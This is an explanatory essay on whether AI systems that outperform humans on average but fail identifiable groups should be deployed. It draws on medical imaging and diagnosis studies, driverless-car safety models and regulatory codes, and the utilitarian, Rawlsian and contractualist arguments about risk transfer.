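# Deploying AI systems that beat average human performance but fail particular groups badly

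## How a system can beat people on average and still fail some of them

Hospitals, courts and car makers now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for judgements that people used to make alone, such as whether an X-ray shows disease or when a car should brake. Defenders of such a system usually compare it with the human baseline, which is the performance of the people or existing practice it would replace or assist. A system is better on average when it makes fewer or less severe errors than the human baseline across the whole population. It can still make more errors than people do for one identifiable group, and people disagree about whether the better average then justifies deployment.

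Suppose a hypothetical set of 100,000 cases is 90% group A and 10% group B. People err in 10% of the cases in each group, for a total of 10,000 errors. An AI system errs in 5% of A's cases and 20% of B's, for a total of 6,500. Total errors fall by 35%, but errors in group B double from 1,000 to 2,000.

Now change one number. Suppose people err in 30% of B's cases. The same system then helps both groups: B's errors fall from 3,000 to 2,000, and the distance between the groups shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. (As a ratio it grows, from three to one to four to one, so even "narrower" depends on the measure.)

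| | Cases | Errors by people, first case | Errors by people, second case | Errors by the system, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 9,000 (10%) | 4,500 (5%) |
| Group B | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 3,000 (30%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 6,500 |

In the first case, B suffers absolute group harm, meaning it does worse with the system than it did under the human baseline. A performance gap exists whenever the system serves one group less well than another, even if neither is worse off than before. The system has the same 15-point performance gap in both cases but causes absolute group harm only in the first. Whether it causes this harm depends on the subgroup baseline, which is the human baseline measured within B alone.

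The gap between two groups can widen even when a system helps both. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed doctors photographs of skin disease and then offered them a suggestion from a model that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. On the eight main diseases, the generalists' leading diagnosis was right 13% of the time before the suggestion and 22% after it. Yet the suggestions also widened the generalists' shortfall in accuracy on dark skin, compared with light skin, by five points. Given the average gain of nine points, their accuracy on dark skin must still have risen, but by less than on light skin. The gap widened because of how the doctors used the suggestions, not because the model was less accurate on dark skin. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare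 Through Machine Learning*, argue on general grounds that evaluators should judge the clinician's final decision and not the algorithm's output alone.

Many reports give only the system's accuracy by group, which is the last column of the table and can't distinguish between the two cases. For example, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines bias as a difference in the system's performance between groups, without comparing it to human performance. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's account of software that helps decide whether to approve medical care in advance, is even less able to distinguish them, because it treats the human reviewers' decisions as correct and counts the software's departures from them as errors. If the software copied a reviewer's prejudice, this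 method would count the result as correct.

Comparing the system's gap between groups with the human gap is a better test, but it can't by itself show that the system leaves any group worse off. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a chest X-ray model that matched or beat radiologists overall, and found that its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' did. This is strong evidence of a performance gap, but a model can have a wider gap than radiologists and still have a lower error rate in every group.

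The comparison that settles the matter sets each group's results with the system beside its results without. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, put this into a formula. For a group of N people, of whom a share π will develop a disease,

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + (λ/N) × (TP − FP × t/(1 − t))

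The term 1 − π is the group's starting position, before any model is used. TP counts the people the model correctly sends for treatment, FP counts those it sends needlessly, and λ is the share of the harm that treatment removes. The threshold t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, and it also determines how much a needless referral counts against a correct one. In the diabetes example, t is 15%, so a needless referral cancels 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, of a correct one.

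A study of 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a British research database, compared a diabetes model with a policy of treating no one, which is easier to beat than a working doctor. Per 10,000 people, the score rose from 9,380 to 9,435 for Asian patients and from 9,801 to 9,808 for white patients, narrowing the gap between them by 48. Black patients and those of other ethnicities also gained. Referring a random 5% of people narrowed the white–Asian gap by 25, but only because needless referrals hurt both groups. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

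### Which humans count as the average

The worked example gave people a single error rate. In practice, someone has to choose whose errors to count, and that choice can decide whether a system beats people on average. For general abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A sample of all ages and states of health would include babies and people with cognitive decline, which, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, makes "human level" easier for an AI to reach.

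In skilled work, the "average human" usually means the typical practitioner. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial system with the modelled average of 1,258 British mammogram readers. The system caught about as many cancers (88.7% against 87.5%) and correctly cleared more healthy breasts (87.4% against 79.2%). The test set was deliberately hard and rich in cancers. Lunit, the system's maker, funded the research but had no part in producing it. The result also depends on which readers the system is compared with. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, an earlier generation of commercial systems did worse on mammograms than radiologists as a whole but no worse than the least experienced of them.

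Other studies compare the system with the best practitioner. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best result as the human score. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, compares its car with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road when a conflict arises. Waymo can make the standard stricter by shortening the model's response time, which is rather like choosing a higher percentile of drivers. A car could outperform the drivers around it, some of whom are drunk or distracted, and still do worse than the model.

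Current practice, including its lapses, is another benchmark. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung-screening studies, cites one in which experienced radiologists' everyday decisions agreed with national guidance 71.6% of the time. Practice can also be better than any one practitioner. In the Region of Southern Denmark, two radiologists read each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements, so an AI that matches one reader has not yet matched the service.

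Whether a system leaves anyone worse off depends on how it compares with current practice, which it would replace. An ideal driver or a champion expert is a target rather than a baseline. The quality of current practice also differs by group. Groh and colleagues found that doctors without AI help were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and no different in two. The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, and none of the studies took place where most patients have darker skin.

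Human standards can also work better for some groups than for others. Doctors grade knee arthritis on X-rays using a scale from the 1960s that was based on a white British population. Grote and Keeling describe an algorithm trained on a more varied American sample that accounted for far more of the extra pain Black patients reported than the scale did. This resembles the second worked case, with people as the main source of the problem.

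The baseline also depends on which doctor a patient would otherwise have seen. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, generalists using the ordinary version of the model were still five points less accurate than dermatologists without it. Seeing a generalist who uses the model is therefore better for a patient who would otherwise have seen an unaided generalist, but worse for one who would have seen a dermatologist.

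### Why systems fail unevenly

The simplest cause is a shortage of training examples from the group the system fails. Training usually adjusts a model to lower its average error. In the worked example, one percentage point of error is 900 cases in group A and 100 in group B, so the same improvement in error rate lowers the average nine times as much when it happens in A. In a summary of their work, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues mention genetic tools for setting doses of blood-thinning drugs, which worked well for people of European ancestry but missed important variants common in African Americans. The same shortage makes failure hard to measure, because estimates based on few cases have wide margins of error.

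Labels can also cause harm when they record the care people received instead of the care they needed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra help. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so the software scored them as less needy. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy by group would have missed the problem.

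A system can also fail a group when it applies one threshold to groups with different base rates of a condition. Type 2 diabetes is three to five times as common in Britain's minority ethnic communities as in the rest of the population. A model that ignores ethnicity gives the same score to an Asian and a white patient who are otherwise alike, so some Asian patients whose real risk exceeds the 15% cut-off score below it. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that such a model underestimated Asian patients' risk and benefited them less as a group than a model that included ethnicity.

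Better scores do not entirely remove the problem. Suppose a test catches 80% of the ill people in each of two groups of 1,000, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are ill. If 100 people in one group are ill, the test flags 80 of them and about 53 of the 900 healthy people (6%). If 300 people in the other group are ill, it flags 240 of them and 160 of the 700 healthy people (23%). Grote and Keeling set out the general result that when base rates differ and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, error rates must also differ unless prediction is perfect.

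A system can fail a group because the instrument supplying its data is less accurate for that group. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed in pigs that skin pigment weakens the signal. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) checked five home devices against blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients in England. Readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. This small difference matters near the cut-off for seeking help. When blood oxygen was actually low, the devices gave readings above that cut-off in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. An AI system that uses these readings as input starts with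 the same error.

Failures are hardest to find in subgroups that nobody labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the model's misses noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. After labelling the images for drains, the team found an AUC of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung images, so the easy cases dominated the average. The model was weakest on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger and for whom a detector would be most useful.

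Breaking down the results by race, sex and age would not have exposed that. The problem persists. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the patient information developers have available.

### Harm by chance and harm by group

Replacing people with a system nearly always changes who suffers the errors, even when the number of errors stays the same. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* ran an AI over 249,402 Danish screenings. When the AI's cut-off was set to match the first readers' average sensitivity, it flagged 1,292 cancers and they flagged 1,291, but some of the cancers were different. The AI flagged 126 cancers that were found only later, between screenings, compared with the readers' 39, but it missed more of the cancers that the screening programme had caught.

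If the AI had replaced the first reader, some women would have been better off and others worse off. If nobody could tell beforehand which women those were, each would have faced about the same odds as before. Philosophers use the term "ex ante prospects" for a person's chances of gain and loss before anyone knows who will be harmed. In the Danish results, however, the types of cancer detected varied across several subgroups, so the results were not pure chance.

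If the system's 6,500 errors in the worked example were spread evenly over all 100,000 cases, everyone's chance of an error would drop from 10% to 6.5%. Some people would still suffer an error that a human would have avoided, but even they would have faced a lower risk with the system. In the example as given, though, members of B can learn in advance that their chance of an error has risen from 10% to 20%. This is risk transfer, in which total risk falls while the risk to a distinguishable group rises. Which groups are distinguishable depends on what people have measured. For example, the missed collapsed lungs could have been mistaken for bad luck until somebody labelled the chest drains.

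There are four positions on what to do in such a case. One is to deploy the system if it reduces total harm, regardless of who bears the harm that remains. A second, stricter position is to deploy it only if no group ends up worse off than under its own subgroup baseline. A third is to choose whatever leaves the worst-served group best off, even if total harm is higher. The fourth is selective deployment, which means using the system only for groups or conditions in which it performs well. In the first case, A's cases would go to the system and B's to people, for 5,500 errors in all.

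## The case for deploying whatever reduces total harm

The simplest of the four positions is to count the harms on each side and choose the option with fewer. It assumes that every serious harm counts equally, whoever suffers it, so people harmed by delay count as much as people harmed by a new system. If the system causes fewer harms in total than the human baseline, withholding it allows harm that deployment would have prevented. In the first worked case, keeping people in charge would spare group B 1,000 errors but expose group A to 4,500 more.

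Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon, makes this case for driverless cars. In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he compared American road deaths, more than 100 a day, to losing a planeload of people daily. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes his analogy with medical trials, which doctors stop early when a treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter urging governments to remove obstacles to deploying the cars. Axios (2026), in *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue*, reported that Waymo employees produced the study they relied on, and that no other developer publishes comparable data. The signatories want every company to report its crashes in a standard form, which their argument needs because Waymo's results can't show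 that another company's cars reduce total harm.

### Choosing without knowing one's group

Members of group B may wonder why they should accept a bargain that doubles their errors. The economist John Harsanyi offered an answer in the 1950s, which Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C*, sets out. Imagine choosing between two arrangements for society with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in it, complete with that person's tastes and circumstances. If the n people in a society would have utilities (levels of wellbeing) u₁ to uₙ, the chooser's expected utility is

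(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

A rational chooser picks the arrangement with the highest average, which is also the one with the highest total if the population is the same size either way. In the worked example, the chooser has a 90% chance of being in group A and a 10% chance of being in B. With the system, the chance of suffering an error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, compared with 10% when people do the job. If all errors are equally bad, the chooser picks the system.

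The proof depends on assumptions that critics reject. Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, questions the assumption of equal chances and the idea that all observers would rank other people's lives in the same way. Amartya Sen objected that the numbers economists use to describe choices between gambles may not measure how well off people are. These doubts matter less when the options differ only in how many people die, and more when a system misses fewer cancers but causes more needless biopsies, because someone then has to decide how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer.

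The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own place, but he gave the chooser no probabilities and arrived at principles that protect the worst-off. Harsanyi objected that those principles allow no trade-offs. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither man made a technical mistake, because Rawls was modelling autonomy and reciprocity between people and Harsanyi an impersonal point of view. Harsanyi's formula therefore can't persuade anyone who rejects the impersonal point of view.

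### What waiting costs in the RAND model

The classic attempt to estimate the effects of delay is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. They compared releasing driverless cars to consumers once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, and estimated road deaths under each policy across hundreds of possible futures.

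RAND's main finding was that the 10% policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) includes passages from the report with stronger findings. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures, potentially hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives in every future, in many cases by more than half a million.

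RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars account for 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the model, people adopt the cars faster if they are released later, but this doesn't make up for the 20-year delay. The later cars take 30 years to account for 80% of miles driven, compared with 40 for the early cars. The early cars are also expected to improve quickly because their software learns from the miles it drives. By 2035, five years before the later cars go on sale, the early cars are about 90% safer than human drivers.

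Much therefore depends on how far cars can improve without widespread use. If they can improve quickly without it, waiting might lead to few or no extra deaths, but the report calls this implausible. Waymo's later record casts some doubt on that judgement. Its employees reported that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over just 56.7 million driverless miles. If that figure holds, a company can make its cars well over 10% safer than human drivers before they are in general use, and the trade-off between deploying early and waiting for safer cars is smaller than it looked in 2017.

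The model does not distinguish victims by group. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists its inputs as growth in driving, changes in the safety of ordinary cars, when and how widely driverless cars are adopted, their effect on demand for travel, their safety at first and over time, and whether owners can upgrade them. None of these separates passengers from pedestrians. Suppose human drivers would kill 800 vehicle occupants and 200 pedestrians. Driverless cars that killed 640 occupants and 260 pedestrians would be 10% safer and would pass the test, while raising pedestrian deaths by 30%. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar objection from the philosopher Patrick Lin, that making one group safer may make another less safe. The RAND figures can't be used to answer this objection, because they would be the same however the deaths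 were distributed.

Kalra and Groves are also more cautious than their headline. They say that the model makes no predictions and only works out the consequences of a user's assumptions. They warn that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than a delay would, so the best threshold probably lies somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and denied that it had influenced the report.)

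### Positive risk balance

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, wrote an ethical code under which authorities may not license an automated driving system unless it promises less total harm than human driving, or "a positive balance of risks" (rule 2). Engineers now call this test positive risk balance. According to Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, people usually apply it by comparing death rates, although a fuller version would also count injuries and check whether pedestrians and cyclists face more risk.

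Under rule 2, a car that fails the test should not get a licence, but the rule doesn't imply that every car that passes should get one. Rules 3 and 6 come closer to the total-harm position. Under rule 3, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep automated cars off the road if the balance is fundamentally positive, and under rule 6 introducing the cars "may be" ethically required. The key findings published by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, are stronger than the rules, describing automated driving as an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents.

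Other parts of the code go against judging systems by total harm alone. Rule 2 begins by placing the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations. Rule 5 asks designers to keep the risk to vulnerable road users as low as possible. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another when an accident is unavoidable, and forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved. Rule 9 concerns how a car behaves in a crash, so it doesn't directly settle whether a regulator may license a car that saves passengers overall and kills more cyclists, but it makes it hard to treat a positive balance as the commission's whole answer.

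### Who is in the other 10%

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described on Twitter a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he asked. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied, "Let's talk about the 10%." She suggested that if developers had trained the AI mostly on data from white men, it might consistently do worse for women and Black patients, so the answer would depend on who the patient was.

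*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* (2022) reproduces the exchange and asks how much the AI's failures overlap with the human's. If the AI fails only patients the human would also have failed, everyone should choose the AI. But suppose human surgeons cure 80% of every group, while the AI cures 95% of one group of 800 patients and 70% of another group of 200. The AI then cures 900 of the 1,000, which is Hinton's 90%, but it cures only 140 patients in the smaller group, where human surgeons would cure 160.

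Sending the smaller group to human surgeons would raise the total to 920. Someone who cares only about total harm should therefore agree with Crawford here, provided the hospital can tell the groups apart in advance and keeps its human surgeons. The two sides disagree when such a split is impossible or too expensive. Self-driving cars are an example, because a pedestrian, unlike a surgical patient, can't choose whether a human or an AI is driving the approaching car.

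Crawford's example also needs a comparison with how surgeons perform for the same group. Human surgeons may have the same biases, in which case the AI could still be the better choice for a Black woman. If nobody has broken the results down by group, a patient can judge only by the overall rates, which favour the AI.

### Holding medical AI to a lower standard

Some defenders would deploy systems that are less accurate than people. In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) compare an AI making decisions alone with the best human who is reasonably available. They argue that lower cost and greater speed can each justify accepting lower accuracy, which they define as the share of all predictions that are correct.

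Proponents argue that a hospital can spend the money it saves by using AI on treating other people. They cite a study of diabetic eye screening in Singapore, which estimated that replacing human graders with AI could save about $15 million a year by 2050. The study assumed no loss of accuracy, so it shows that the savings can be large but not that they would justify a loss of accuracy.

The argument from speed uses sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which each hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by roughly 8%. In an invented example, doctors judge 90 of 100 patients correctly and an AI only 80. Five patients die because the doctors miss their sepsis, and ten more die because the correct diagnosis comes too late, a total of 15 deaths. The AI misses ten cases but catches the others early enough to save the patients, so at most ten die. It also treats more people needlessly,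 but antibiotics and fluids do most of them little harm. Measured by deaths, the AI is better on average even though it is less accurate. The example supports counting harms instead of errors, as the total-harm position already does.

The argument from cost is more controversial because the people who gain may not be the people who lose. Mainz and colleagues imagine a cheaper and slightly less accurate AI for diagnosing stomach cancer, with the savings going to patients with broken ankles. A strict utilitarian accepts this trade if total wellbeing rises. Many other philosophers hold that small benefits to any number of people cannot outweigh grave harm to a few. Mainz and colleagues don't take a side, and note that their argument still holds when the savings go to patients with more serious illnesses. They suspect it also extends to fairness but leave that question for later work, so their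 paper does not defend deploying a system that fails one ethnic group.

### Whether anyone can know the total at launch

Koopman and Wagner point out that the RAND model assumed a perfect measurement of safety on the day of release, which no developer has in practice. According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, automated cars would have to drive 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that they are safer than a human driver. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock would take more than 12 years to cover the necessary distance, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks. Developers would therefore have to deploy the cars before they had the proof of safety meant to justify deployment.

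Defenders reply that waiting is also a decision under uncertainty, and that people die while regulators wait. Koopman and Wagner propose launching on a reasonable expectation of safety, backed by rigorous engineering and as much testing as practicable. The company must then monitor near misses and fix problems before deaths accumulate. This is a sensible way to limit total deaths, but it protects small groups less well. If cyclists made up one in 50 road deaths, reaching the same confidence about cyclists would take about 50 times as many miles. A company could show that its cars reduce deaths overall long before anyone knew whether they killed more cyclists.

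### Early users and later ones

Deploying driverless cars early can also put today's road users at risk mainly for the benefit of future ones. Schneier quotes a co-author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused as many deaths as driverless cars have. The comparison is incomplete, because deaths in a trial count against a drug only if they exceed those among patients who didn't get it. But pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, haven't agreed to take part.

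In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra replies that society already lets new human drivers with modest skills onto the road because they can only improve by driving. The 10% policy is more demanding, since the first cars must already beat the average driver. Early road users as a whole therefore benefit from the start, and the objection applies mainly to any group among them whose risk rises. The objection is stronger against releasing cars that are still worse than people so that they learn faster.

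### People who already know their group

Harsanyi's chooser doesn't know who they will be, and Rawls's choosers lack all knowledge of their personal characteristics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. Real people know who they are, so a member of group B who has seen the error rates would take little comfort from having had a 90% chance of being someone else.

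A defender can answer that the thought experiment is meant to identify what someone with equal concern for everybody would choose, not to describe consent. That person should ignore their own group, whether A or B. This answers the charge that Harsanyi got the facts wrong, but it doesn't show that equal concern means looking only at the sum, which is where he and Rawls disagreed.

Defenders also point out that the status quo has identifiable victims. Slotkin notes that crashes are the second leading cause of death for American children and young adults. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns of "risk hot spots", where a driverless car's failures fall on vulnerable groups, but accepts that human driving has its own hot spots, such as drunk driving. Doctors, too, often diagnose less accurately on darker skin. A regulator who refuses a new system leaves all these people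 exposed to existing harms, and so is also choosing who gets hurt.

This reply is most convincing when the people harmed now are the ones critics want to protect, as in the second worked case, where human practice already fails group B and the system helps. In the first case, refusing to deploy would hurt people in group A, and the defender has to argue that their greater number justifies deployment. The defender could soften this by saying that gains and losses even out, because people who lose from one system will gain from the next. That holds only if different groups lose each time. A group with few examples in one system's training data may well have few in the next, so its members could lose repeatedly while total harm keeps falling.

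## The case for making no group worse off

The second position requires a system to reduce total harm and to leave no group worse off than under its own subgroup baseline. This would prevent a group from losing repeatedly while total harm falls. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue for a version of this position for automated vehicles. They consider a positive risk balance, meaning less total harm than human drivers cause, necessary but not sufficient.

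Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the United States, where about 40,000 people a year die on the roads, about 20,000 children would die each year. The cars would still pass the positive risk balance test because total deaths would fall. Koopman and Widen admit that such a clear-cut outcome is unlikely, though driverless cars have driven past stopped school buses. They think the example shows that total deaths can fall in a way the public would not accept.

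The victims' age accounts for some of the shock. Koopman's later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, describes a hypothetical case that depends less on age. Affluent people ride in robotaxis that never kill a passenger, while deaths triple among pedestrians who can't afford the rides. Pedestrian deaths would rise from 7,522, the 2022 figure, to about 22,600. Total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%, but everyone killed would be a pedestrian.

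A system that lowers total harm but makes one group worse off transfers risk to that group. Koopman and Widen treat avoiding risk transfer as a separate requirement, which low total harm can't satisfy. Koopman compares safety requirements to air and water in a sealed room, where extra air doesn't help someone dying of thirst. He and Widen accept that the requirement may reduce the technology's safety benefit. Their version is milder than a ban on making any group worse off, because they would minimize all risk transfer but prohibit it only for vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.

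### Risk subsidy

The choice of baseline can also hide a loss. Suppose the cars now on the road, many of them old, cause 100 deaths over some distance. Over the same distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking cause 80 when people drive them and 90 when a computer does. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement on existing cars because the better brakes more than offset the harm from the computer driver, which makes the new car 12.5% more dangerous than it would be with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of a partly automated system whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, although the cars were reportedly still much safer than the average American car.

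A change that makes everyone safer can hide another that shifts risk onto one group. Suppose a company sells a car with brakes that protect everyone and a computer driver that endangers only cyclists. Cyclists may be no worse off than they are today, but still worse off than if the company had sold the brakes alone. They have a strong complaint, because the company could have done that.

### The European recommendation

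*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group advising the European Commission, proposes a stricter rule. The first of its 20 recommendations is that automated vehicles should cause no more physical harm to their users and other road users than conventional driving does. It adds that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should face a higher risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving.

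Two further conditions make the recommendation demanding. Cleaner air or less congestion can't make up for an increase in physical harm, and the test applies to each new model or software update, so a company can't excuse a dangerous update by pointing to its fleet's good average. Bonnefon and colleagues also address risk subsidies by calling for a comparison with conventional vehicles that have the same safety features.

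The rule is hard to check. The group itself warns that conclusive figures on deaths and injuries may take decades, and by then a company will have replaced the software many times. It therefore recommends tracking near-collisions and the performance of individual functions, such as recognising traffic lights. These measures give earlier warning, but someone still has to show that they predict injuries to each category of road user. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council welcomed the recommendations but wanted a stronger stance on the baseline.

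### Small choices over millions of trips

Designers can transfer risk from some people to others through choices whose effects are too small to notice on a single trip. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) illustrates this with the bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of some cars. It protects the car in a collision but makes the impact worse for a pedestrian or cyclist. Over enough collisions the bar changes who dies, even though investigators may be unable to blame it for any particular death.

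A driverless car's software can reduce total deaths while putting one group at greater risk. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Rahwan observes that a car's position in its lane, or how aggressively it overtakes, can alter the risks for cyclists. Suppose that a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry a billion times a year, and that driving slightly closer to the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk of death from 10 in a billion to 15 but lowers the occupant's from 20 in a billion to 10. Nobody would notice the difference on one trip, but each year five more cyclists and ten fewer occupants would die. A designer who considered only total deaths would move the car closer to the cyclist.

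In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) found a similar choice in a patent. The patent describes a driverless car that, when travelling between a large truck and a small car, moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars, who never agreed to this, would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers. Goodall adds that software that keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles could lead to more crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer.

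These examples compare two ways of programming a car. Drivers of small cars might still be safer beside Goodall's driverless car than beside a human driver. If so, the first European recommendation would permit the design. It would even permit a car that made only its passengers safer, provided cyclists were no worse off than before.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Koopman and Widen argue mostly from what the public will accept. The public can be mistaken, so defenders of the rule also need a moral reason not to harm one group for the greater benefit of another. Rawls offered one when he objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A patient may accept a painful operation to improve her health, because she both suffers the pain and gets the benefit. When a system helps group A but harms group B, B's members suffer for a benefit that goes to other people.

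The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a theory along these lines, called contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains that, under this theory, an action is right if and only if it is permitted by a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and they can't add their complaints together. If we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of people a mild headache, we must save Ann.

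In the first worked case, the system raises the chance of an error affecting each member of group B by 10 percentage points. Leaving the decisions to people denies each member of group A a 5-point reduction in that chance. Each member of B has a stronger complaint than any member of A, and A's larger size doesn't change that.

Under this reasoning, a higher chance of harm is a ground for complaint even before anyone knows whether the harm will happen. Scanlon originally based complaints on outcomes instead. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends ex ante contractualism, in which complaints depend on each person's prospects at the time of the decision. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

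| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 | Certain paralysis of one leg |
| Shared-risk | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 | A 0.1% chance of death |
| Known-victims | Saves 999,000 children unharmed but fails 1,000 whose names are known | 1,000 | Certain death |

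Rüger scores full health as 10, life with one paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. Each child then scores 8 with the paralysing vaccine and an expected 9.99 (0.999 × 10) with the shared-risk vaccine. Someone who cared only about Ann, one of the million, would therefore choose the shared-risk vaccine for her. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so whoever dies, the decision-maker can tell each family that the choice was in their own child's interest.

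With the known-victims vaccine, the decision-maker can't say this to 1,000 of the families, because their children would score 8 with the paralysing vaccine but score 0 with this one. The shared-risk and known-victims vaccines both total 9.99 million, so adding up the scores can't distinguish them. Frick ranks the shared-risk vaccine first, the paralysing one second and the known-victims one last.

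An AI system that cut everyone's chance of an error from 10% to 6.5% would resemble the shared-risk vaccine. A system that doubled the chance of an error for a known group would resemble the known-victims vaccine, though in a milder form.

Frick's theory still permits some losses to a known group. Suppose the system cut A's error rate from 30% to 5% while raising B's from 10% to 20%. Without the system, each A member's risk of an error would be 25 points higher; with it, each B member's risk would be 10 points higher. A's members therefore have the stronger complaint, so ex ante contractualism favours the system even though B ends up worse off.

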